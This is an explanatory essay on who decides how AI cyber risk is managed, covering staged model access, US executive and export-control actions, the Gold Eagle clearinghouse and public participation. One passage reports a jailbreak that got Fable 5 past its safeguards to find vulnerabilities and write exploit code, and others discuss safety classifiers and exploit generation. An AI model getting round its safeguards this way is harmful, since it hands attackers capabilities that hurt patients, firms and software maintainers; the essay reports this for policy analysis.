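# Who Should Decide How AI Cyber Risk Is Managed, and How the Public Could Take Part

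## What has to be decided about AI and cyber risk?

Cyber risk is the chance that someone will break into, disable or steal from a computer system, combined with the harm that would follow. AI has changed this risk because models can now search software for flaws and write code to exploit them, which used to take skilled people weeks. The companies that build these models and the governments that oversee them have to decide who may use them, when, and with what precautions. Those decisions affect almost everyone who depends on a computer, including hospital patients and bank customers who have never bought an AI product.

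A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An *exploit* is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw. A *patch* is a software change that removes it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so no patch exists. Once a patch comes out, the flaw becomes an *N-day*, which is publicly known and can still be exploited on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

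In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's new model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the vulnerability to crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs of the model cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

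Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. The skill came from general improvement at reading code, reasoning about it and working unsupervised, so it helps both defenders and attackers. Both find flaws by guessing where a program will fail and testing the guess, and they can use the result to write either a patch or an exploit. When tested on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had one by morning.

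When attackers and defenders have the same AI tool, attackers still have an advantage because defenders have more to do. An attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit and strike. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a defender has to find the flaw, build a patch, test it, release it and then wait for owners to install it. Attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw, by comparing the new version with the old one. Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Owners can take much longer to install a patch. New Zealand's national cyber agency, the NCSC, found that attackers were still successfully exploiting some flaws up to two years after disclosure.

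The best evidence so far is mixed on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested models in five private software environments. The models scored better at repair than at attack in two environments and worse in three. After a defender had stopped the first exploit, another got through in 92 of 524 test intervals. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined real products through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Large US firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. The share of those vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change.

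That is good news for early access, though less so than the two-thirds figure suggests. The extra disclosures did not help attackers, but attacks did not clearly fall either. Mosk could also see only that vendors had issued fixes, not whether anyone had installed them. Slow repair may well limit defenders more than slow discovery does. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a modelling study of connected systems, concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough as a defence, because a backlog of known, unrepaired flaws also leaves systems exposed. Whether attackers or defenders gain more therefore depends a good deal on what people decide about access and repair.

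### Six decisions, each part fact and part value

Managing AI cyber risk involves at least six decisions, though public argument tends to treat them as a single decision about whether to release a model. A person can be bold on one and cautious on another. Each includes some questions that evidence could in principle answer and some that evidence won't settle.

| Decision | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
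|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model | How much does it add to the tools attackers already have? How many attacks would it prevent? | How much added harm do the benefits of wide use justify? |
| Who gets it first | Whose software do most people depend on? Who can patch quickly? | Should early protection go to the largest number, or to those least able to protect themselves? |
| What safeguards it carries | How often do filters stop attackers, and how often do they block honest defenders? | How many blocked defenders is one stopped attacker worth? |
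| When to disclose the flaws it finds | How long does a fix take? How soon would somebody else find the flaw? | Do users deserve a warning before a fix exists, if attackers will read it too? |
| Who pays for repair | What does repair cost, and who is able to do it? | Should the bill go to the finder, the maker, the user or the taxpayer? |
| What remaining risk to accept | How likely are losses after all these measures, and how large? | How much is too much, and for whom? |

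One decision is when to disclose security flaws. People who find a flaw customarily give the product's maker 90 days to fix it, sometimes with a 30-day extension, before they publish it. This works if the maker can patch the flaw before someone else finds it, and Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is making that less likely. Researchers can track whether this is true, but whether to leave a clinic unaware of a flaw for three months, for its own protection, is a value judgment.

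Repairing vulnerabilities involves the same mixture. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic paid outside experts to check reports before sending them on, so as not to flood maintainers. The maintainers still had to fix the software, and many who maintain free software are volunteers.

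Value judgements also sit inside calculations that look purely technical. Landolt and colleagues treat release as a game in which a lab chooses how many weeks defenders have a model before everyone else gets it. The lab's payoff is

U = u − c × ℓ

where u is the welfare of defenders (a negative number, since it counts the damage they suffer and what they spend), ℓ is the number of weeks the lab holds the model back from the public, and c is the cost of each week's delay. With estimates for Mythos Preview and two flaws in play, the best head start comes out at 24 weeks; with one flaw it is 12. Yet nobody can observe c. The researchers tried a range of values and settled on one, and a higher value shortens the head start. They also set the damage from every flaw at one unit a week, whoever suffers it. These are reasonable simplifications, but someone who thinks a closed emergency ward is worse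 than a closed web shop would put in other numbers and get another date. (The factual inputs are soft too: a panel of AI personas estimated how fast each side works.)

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists speak of an external cost when part of the cost of a deal falls on someone outside it. A developer earns revenue from releasing a model, and its customers get to use it. If an attacker then uses the model to shut down a clinic's records system, patients who had no part in the deal are harmed. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, makes the general point that the risk left after precautions falls on users and affected communities, and that the people harmed are not always users. Cyber losses spread especially easily. Mosk cites research that traces them through supply chains and the payment system to firms that no one had attacked.

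In the game above, the lab counts every loss to defenders as if it were its own. A real company does so only as far as law, reputation or conscience makes it. If a company gives defenders' losses half their true weight, the head start shrinks as much as it would if c doubled.

A company's own interest can also lead it to release a tool too late. It gets blamed when a criminal uses its model but gets little credit for the break-ins the model prevents, so it may hold back a tool that would protect people on balance. The people who go without protection during the delay are outsiders too. The external-cost argument can therefore support earlier release as well as later release. In both cases it gives a reason to doubt that a company acting in its own interest will choose the right date, and so a reason to bring outsiders' losses into the decision, whether through liability, regulation or a share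 in deciding.

### Risk tolerance and risk thresholds

NIST defines *risk tolerance* as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. This definition suits a firm risking its own money, but it works badly when one party makes the decision and another bears the loss. For AI and cyber risk, a wider definition is more useful, covering how much risk a decision-maker will accept, and to whom, in return for a benefit. A *risk threshold* turns tolerance into a rule by stating the level of risk or capability at which a set response is required, such as adding safeguards or stopping a release.

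Older industries write safety rules in terms of harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, where a company takes certain precautions if its model can do a certain thing. In a cyber example from *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a threshold based on risk might require that a model raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. Such a threshold is more principled than one based on capability but much harder to apply, because somebody has to estimate the likelihood.

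*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds that companies had published and found almost no probabilities in them. A model is either over the threshold or under it, and the threshold often rests on an undefined phrase such as "meaningful uplift" (Microsoft) or "sufficient uplift" (Google). Many companies leave unclear whether they are judging the model alone or the model in the hands of an expert. They also concentrate on spectacular new attacks at the expense of ordinary ones such as phishing, which AI could make much more common. A few companies have used numbers. The start-up Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity but later dropped the figure.

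One decision is which baseline to use when judging a new model's risk. If each company asks only whether its new model is much more dangerous than the models already on the market, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep", but notes that a company that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind competitors that don't. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that developers often leave out safety margins for errors in their own tests and rarely explain how to combine separate risks into one verdict. It also says that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused.

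Jackson and colleagues propose to fix part of this with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the steps of an attack by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. These would help with the factual half of the problem, but not with deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, states that the acceptable failure rate cannot come from data or from the developer, and that people outside the company have to set it before testing can yield a pass or a fail. Experts seem broadly to agree. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 of them and found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold.

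### Release now, or after 90 days?

An example with invented numbers shows how much two people can settle by agreeing on the facts. A developer can release a model to everyone today, or first give it only to the makers of widely used software for 90 days so they can patch their products. Large firms write much of their own software and would use the model to check it, so waiting leaves them more exposed to attackers who have other tools. Small hospitals buy their software and have nobody to run the model, so they benefit only from the patches the makers ship.

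| All figures invented; losses over one year | Release now | Release after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wave of break-ins at large firms, costing $1,000 million | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of a wave of shutdowns at small hospitals, costing $200 million | 30% | 10% |
| Expected loss if every dollar counts the same | $260 million | $320 million |
| Weighted loss if a hospital's dollar counts five times | 500 | 400 |

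Daniel and Ruth accept every probability in the table. Daniel counts all dollars equally, so he would release now. Ruth would wait, because she counts a dollar lost by a small hospital as five. The hospital has no reserves, and diverting an ambulance does harm that doesn't appear in the accounts. Daniel can reply that a large firm's losses also fall on people, such as its staff and suppliers. Waiting becomes the better choice when the weight on the hospital's losses is above 2.5, but they can't learn from further study of hackers whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.

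The decision still depends on facts as well as values. If small hospitals install so few patches within 90 days that waiting lowers their risk only from 30% to 25%, the tipping point rises from 2.5 to 10. Ruth should then release at once, even though her values haven't changed. This is why the gap in Mosk's evidence about installation matters so much to anyone who cares about hospitals.

People like Ruth and Daniel could take part in the decision in several ways. A poll would ask each of them separately and record one answer for each side. In a consultation, officials invite comments on a plan and then decide, but they don't hear from people who never learn of it or lack the time to write. Schuett and colleagues used both methods, asking experts to rate 98 statements and inviting the public to comment, and neither required participants to answer one another. Bargaining brings the sides together.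 The large firms might offer to pay for the hospitals' updates in return for an early release, and both could accept without changing their minds about what is fair. Sometimes that will be the best result available, provided the hospitals are represented in the negotiations.

In public deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll, people learn about the issue, hear competing views and reason together before they give a judgement. Ruth would have to explain her figure of five to people who find it too high, and Daniel would have to hear how a week without records affects a small hospital. They might finish at four and two, closer than they began but still on opposite sides of 2.5, so somebody would then have to decide.

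## Who makes these decisions now?

Until the spring of 2026, the companies that built frontier models (the most generally capable models of their day) decided for themselves when to release them and to whom. By the autumn, officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a say in many of those decisions, at least for models with strong cyber capabilities. They gained this influence through an executive order, an export-control letter and a lot of private negotiation, without a new statute.

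### Anthropic picks its partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave the model to organisations it chose, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. This is *staged access*, in which selected users get a model before, or instead of, everyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

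Anthropic needed no authority beyond owning the model. It had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials, but it controlled access and set the terms, which included up to $100 million of free use. It published an announcement and technical details of some flaws that already had patches, and promised to report again within 90 days. It also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to the work.

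On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from power, water, health care and telecommunications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the decision followed weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) and the US government. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

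With that criterion, Anthropic made a value judgement about who gets early protection, putting the largest number of people ahead of those least able to protect themselves. A small hospital falls far short of the 100 million people required, so it depends on its suppliers being in the programme. The rule is easy to defend, since repairing one operating system protects more people than repairing one hospital's systems. But a private company chose it, and the people it disadvantages do not appear among those the company consulted.

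In the programme's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

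Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about its severity.

Repair went much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 of the high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted flaws of every severity and found that 97 of the 1,596 reported had been fixed by early June. Part of the gap arose because most of the 90-day disclosure periods were still running. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to write patches.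 Anthropic's decisions about how fast to search therefore also affected how much work volunteers had to do.

### OpenAI lets defenders apply

A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI expanded its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) promised access for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to rely on identity checks like those banks run on new customers, evidence about how people use the model, and criteria objective enough to automate.

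OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the scheme had by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. It would, for example, write a working exploit for a published flaw so that they could check that a repair had worked. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure (power, water, hospitals, banks and telecommunications) got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also run an exploit against a live system for someone authorised to test it.

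OpenAI gave access to far more people than Anthropic did, but it offered them less additional capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic was restricting access to its strongest model. OpenAI also vetted users at its top access level and limited their number. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's design. In October it announced three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and it is moving Glasswing members into one of them.

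Both companies therefore write the criteria and decide on the applications. OpenAI reported that talks with security leaders in federal and state government and large companies informed its approach. A clinic with no security staff has nobody to submit an application, a problem that a hand-picked list can avoid.

### How much risk the companies accept

Company safety frameworks are the closest developers come to stating publicly how much risk they will tolerate. OpenAI's framework sorts cyber capability into levels, including "High" and "Critical". *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* placed OpenAI's next model below Critical because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit unaided. The tests measured capability and did not estimate the probability of harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that they cannot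 capture every way people might use a model.

Anthropic used a relative standard for Fable 5, the model it released to the public in June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the model's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on sale. That baseline shifts as new models go on sale, which leads to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

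Neither company stated how likely or how large a serious loss would have to be before it would withhold a model. Jackson and colleagues found the same gap across the industry. Neither company described asking the public, either. They reported consulting partners, security specialists, software maintainers and officials, all of whom know the subject well and most of whom stood to get the model. Ziosi and colleagues complain that developers underuse methods for involving affected people, and this criticism applies to both companies.

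### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Infighting over how strict and how mandatory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic later said it had worked closely for ten weeks with the White House cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies while officials developed the approach.

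Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in full in the Federal Register (2026), contains the review scheme. Trump gave three bodies 60 days to build it: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies, hospitals and utilities defend their systems.

Under clause 3(a) these agencies create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure a model's cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. This is the most important risk threshold in US policy, and the public cannot read it. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides whether a given model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials may share the assessments with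 AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under clause 3(b), the voluntary part of the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the next stage, when the partners have the model and the public does not. Landolt and colleagues tried to calculate this head start, which matters most to defenders who have to patch.

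Under clause 3(c), which the White House quotes most, nobody may read section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new AI model. The clause limits only what officials can claim to do under that section. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them within ten days.

In parts of the order outside section 3, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's 100-million-person criterion tends to miss these organisations. The order gives them no part in setting the threshold or choosing the partners, and it doesn't provide for public comment.

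The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to several gaps. The order defines a covered frontier model only by a threshold that officials had not yet set. Developers can decline to take part. The work has to be funded from existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 request.

### The June export controls

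Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a government directive to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including that of its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that fast, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

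The department acted under export-control law, which officials had mostly used to restrict chips and computing hardware. HSF Kramer says this was the first time the law had been used to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The firm links the episode to the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, in which officials tell a single exporter that it now needs a licence for a particular product. Officials can issue these letters quickly because they need no general rule or public notice, but everyone else has to guess what would trigger the next one.

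The letter gave no specifics about the danger, so the fullest public explanation comes from Anthropic, the company the government had restricted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration.

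If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. Outsiders can't tell whether the government knew something more or judged that a bypass found within three days of release was a bad sign regardless of what it produced.

Restoring access took 19 days of private talks. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published its side of the arrangement, under which it would give government testers earlier access to major models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside them, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set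 aside computing power for government research and join the new clearinghouse.

Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards. The model relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had already set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. This changed the balance, discussed with the earlier table, between stopping attackers and blocking defenders. Anthropic and a government department made that decision between themselves in June, and programmers found out when the model refused their requests.

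### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI at first had an easier time. On 22 June it released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivalled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that it met little political resistance. Three days later Axios reported that the White House's cyber and science offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next general model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

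Officials made a request but did not issue an order. They could not yet rely on the NSA director's determination, the central part of Trump's scheme, because the classified benchmark was not due until August. OpenAI agreed to the request, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved their participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials could have removed a company if their approval was required, but perhaps not if they were only told who was taking part.

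OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The model was below the Critical level under OpenAI's own framework. The company cooperated because it thought that was the fastest route to a full release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, then examined the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, which also involved Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026).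 This episode left less on the public record than Anthropic's Fable dispute, after which users could at least read what had changed in the safeguards and what they lost as a result.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse Trump ordered opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. It addresses a real problem, because several organisations with the same AI tools will scan the same code and report the same flaws to the same tired maintainers. Hadas Gold reported for CNN (*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*) that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities are to use it to avoid duplicate work, confirm that flaws are genuine and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries.

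Officials would not name the member companies, describing them only as open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies. Attackers could use the list of flaws, which is a reason to keep it secret, but that reason applies much less to a list of members. Without the members' names, outsiders cannot tell whether small hospitals or volunteer maintainers have any part in deciding whose repairs come first.

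Firms also cannot be sure that the flaws they report will stay private. The Treasury had promised banks that their scan results would stay private and away from regulators. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* found that promise hard to reconcile with a programme for sharing findings across government. A lawyer who advises financial firms warned against sharing sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but agreed it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

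Gold Eagle may also now control access to frontier models. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations got frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval through Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for so large a change, but their account fits what Axios had reported about the GPT-5.6 preview.

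### A framework that nobody outside may read

The agencies finished their framework for reviewing models at the start of August, about when it was due. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the framework's contents, and officials planned to discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

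The government can keep a benchmark classified and still make its procedure public. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, and points to how it has handled other technologies with both civilian and military uses. For decades officials published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which export rules applied, but kept their assessment methods classified. She argues that they could do the same for AI by publishing a rough capability level at which review begins and keeping the detailed tests secret. The comparison is imperfect because hacking skill, unlike key length, is not a plain number. But it does at least show that the government could keep its tests secret and still publish deadlines, the name of the deciding official and the grounds for choosing partners.

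Keeping the framework secret also gives large companies a commercial advantage. They have read the rules, so they can design their tests and plan their release dates around them, while a small developer has to guess whether its model is covered. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview given to industry. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

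The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, ten weeks after the framework was completed, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

### The October task force

On 4 October Trump announced another body on his social network, Truth Social: the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Its stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention civil society groups, so this slightly widens the range of groups involved. But the groups the government "engages"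 with have no stated power.

Geller also noticed that CISA was missing. Of the agencies in the June order, CISA works most closely with the hospitals, utilities and local governments that have the most trouble patching.

By late 2026 the six decisions set out earlier had moved by different amounts.

| Decision | Who made it in April 2026 | Who made it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model | The company | The company, after government testing and talks for some of the strongest models |
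| Who gets it first | The company | The company draws up a list; by CNBC's account, the government approves it |
| What safeguards it carries | The company | The company, with some changes worked out in private with officials |
| When to disclose the flaws it finds | The finder, usually after 90 days | Still the finder, with Gold Eagle helping to decide which repairs come first |
| Who pays for repair | Mostly the software's makers and maintainers, with some donations from AI companies | Much the same, since the order relies on existing budgets |
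| What remaining risk to accept | Each company, through its own thresholds | Each company, plus the NSA director, who applies a secret threshold |

The government was most involved in decisions about release and early access. It provided hardly any funding for repair, even though Glasswing stalled at that stage.

### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

The administration denies that it approves models. When Axios reported that the administration had approved GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official said any tests or meetings were voluntary, and the June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

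No official ordered OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back, and the company released it 13 days after the preview began, about when Altman had hoped to. According to Smillie, Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" and thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". A developer might well want government testers to examine a dangerous model, at least so that they share the blame if something goes wrong.

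Critics answer that a request means something different after the export controls. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one, because OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market. The Center is left-leaning and distrusts this administration in particular, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in June. HSF Kramer, which advises businesses and has no obvious stake in the politics, told clients that the threat of sudden export controls made it risky to stay out of the scheme.

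Clause 3(c) of the June order prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licensing scheme, but it doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law to require a company to obtain a licence before foreigners use its product. Anthropic was under such a requirement for 19 days and could not meet the terms without shutting out Americans too.

It is unclear whether the law allows this. The legal forum Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that lacked a basis in statute. But courts act only when somebody sues, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer thinks other companies may also find negotiating faster. One customer, the legal technology firm Legion, did sue over its lost access. But if developers keep settling in private, judges may rarely get to rule on how far the government's power extends.

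For the strongest models from these two companies, the critics have the stronger argument. Each company restricted a model it wanted to sell and regained the freedom to sell it after officials were satisfied. The evidence doesn't apply to every frontier model, since OpenAI released its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in the same month with little trouble. There is no public example of a developer that declined a review, released a comparable model and faced no consequences, which would be the clearest test.

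Calling the current arrangement "licensing" may be too generous, because someone who applies for a licence normally knows the criteria, the deadline and the official responsible, and gets a decision in writing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reported. Both companies have asked for something more predictable. OpenAI wants a repeatable process, and Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Clear rules would help the companies more than the hospital patient, who could still have no part in deciding how much risk those rules allow.

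## Should the decision be shared more widely?

Publishing the rules for frontier models would not settle who should write them. Since Mythos Preview, people have given four main answers to that question. Some would leave the decision with developers, and some with security officials. Others think restricting access is a mistake. A fourth group wants the people who bear the losses to share in the decision.

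### Leave it to the developer

Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before anyone else and could hold the model back at once, whereas Congress would have needed months to pass a law. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) compared the restriction to responsible disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and nobody expects them to ask the public's permission.

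The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also thought Anthropic had acted responsibly. But ARI's *After Mythos* points out that the company did so voluntarily, and that little in the current rules would make the next developer do the same. It cites an allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cyber risk and then released it without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. ARI wants independent checks before release, based on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases for frontier AI are still immature, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to include the results of risk analysis in them.

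Outsiders can also find a developer's judgement hard to follow. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It released Fable 5 a week later. The company may well have finished the safeguards in that week, but the hospitals and bank customers who would be harmed by a mistake had no part in judging whether they were good enough.

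A company can know its model well without knowing how much loss other people will accept, and companies have hardly asked them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10% on consulting the public or regulators about risk tolerance. The graders found no sign that the company had asked the public how much risk it would accept, but gave partial credit because the company drew on research and industry forums.

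Developers could instead agree to follow the judgements of a common body. In Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an academic who helped design Meta's Oversight Board uses nuclear power as a model. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, every US nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because a meltdown at any plant would have brought a political backlash against them all. Such a body is more credible if its assessors are independent experts, companies are worse off for staying out, the whole industry belongs, and regulators, insurers or courts back its judgements. Glasswing fell well short of this because OpenAI was not a member and the members could not block a release. US law could provide some backing for such a body, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it.

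The essay also warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel, with newcomers having to ask established companies for licences. Even a well-designed body would be better at making companies keep their promises than at deciding what they should promise. If all its members come from the industry, the industry still decides how much risk everyone else runs.

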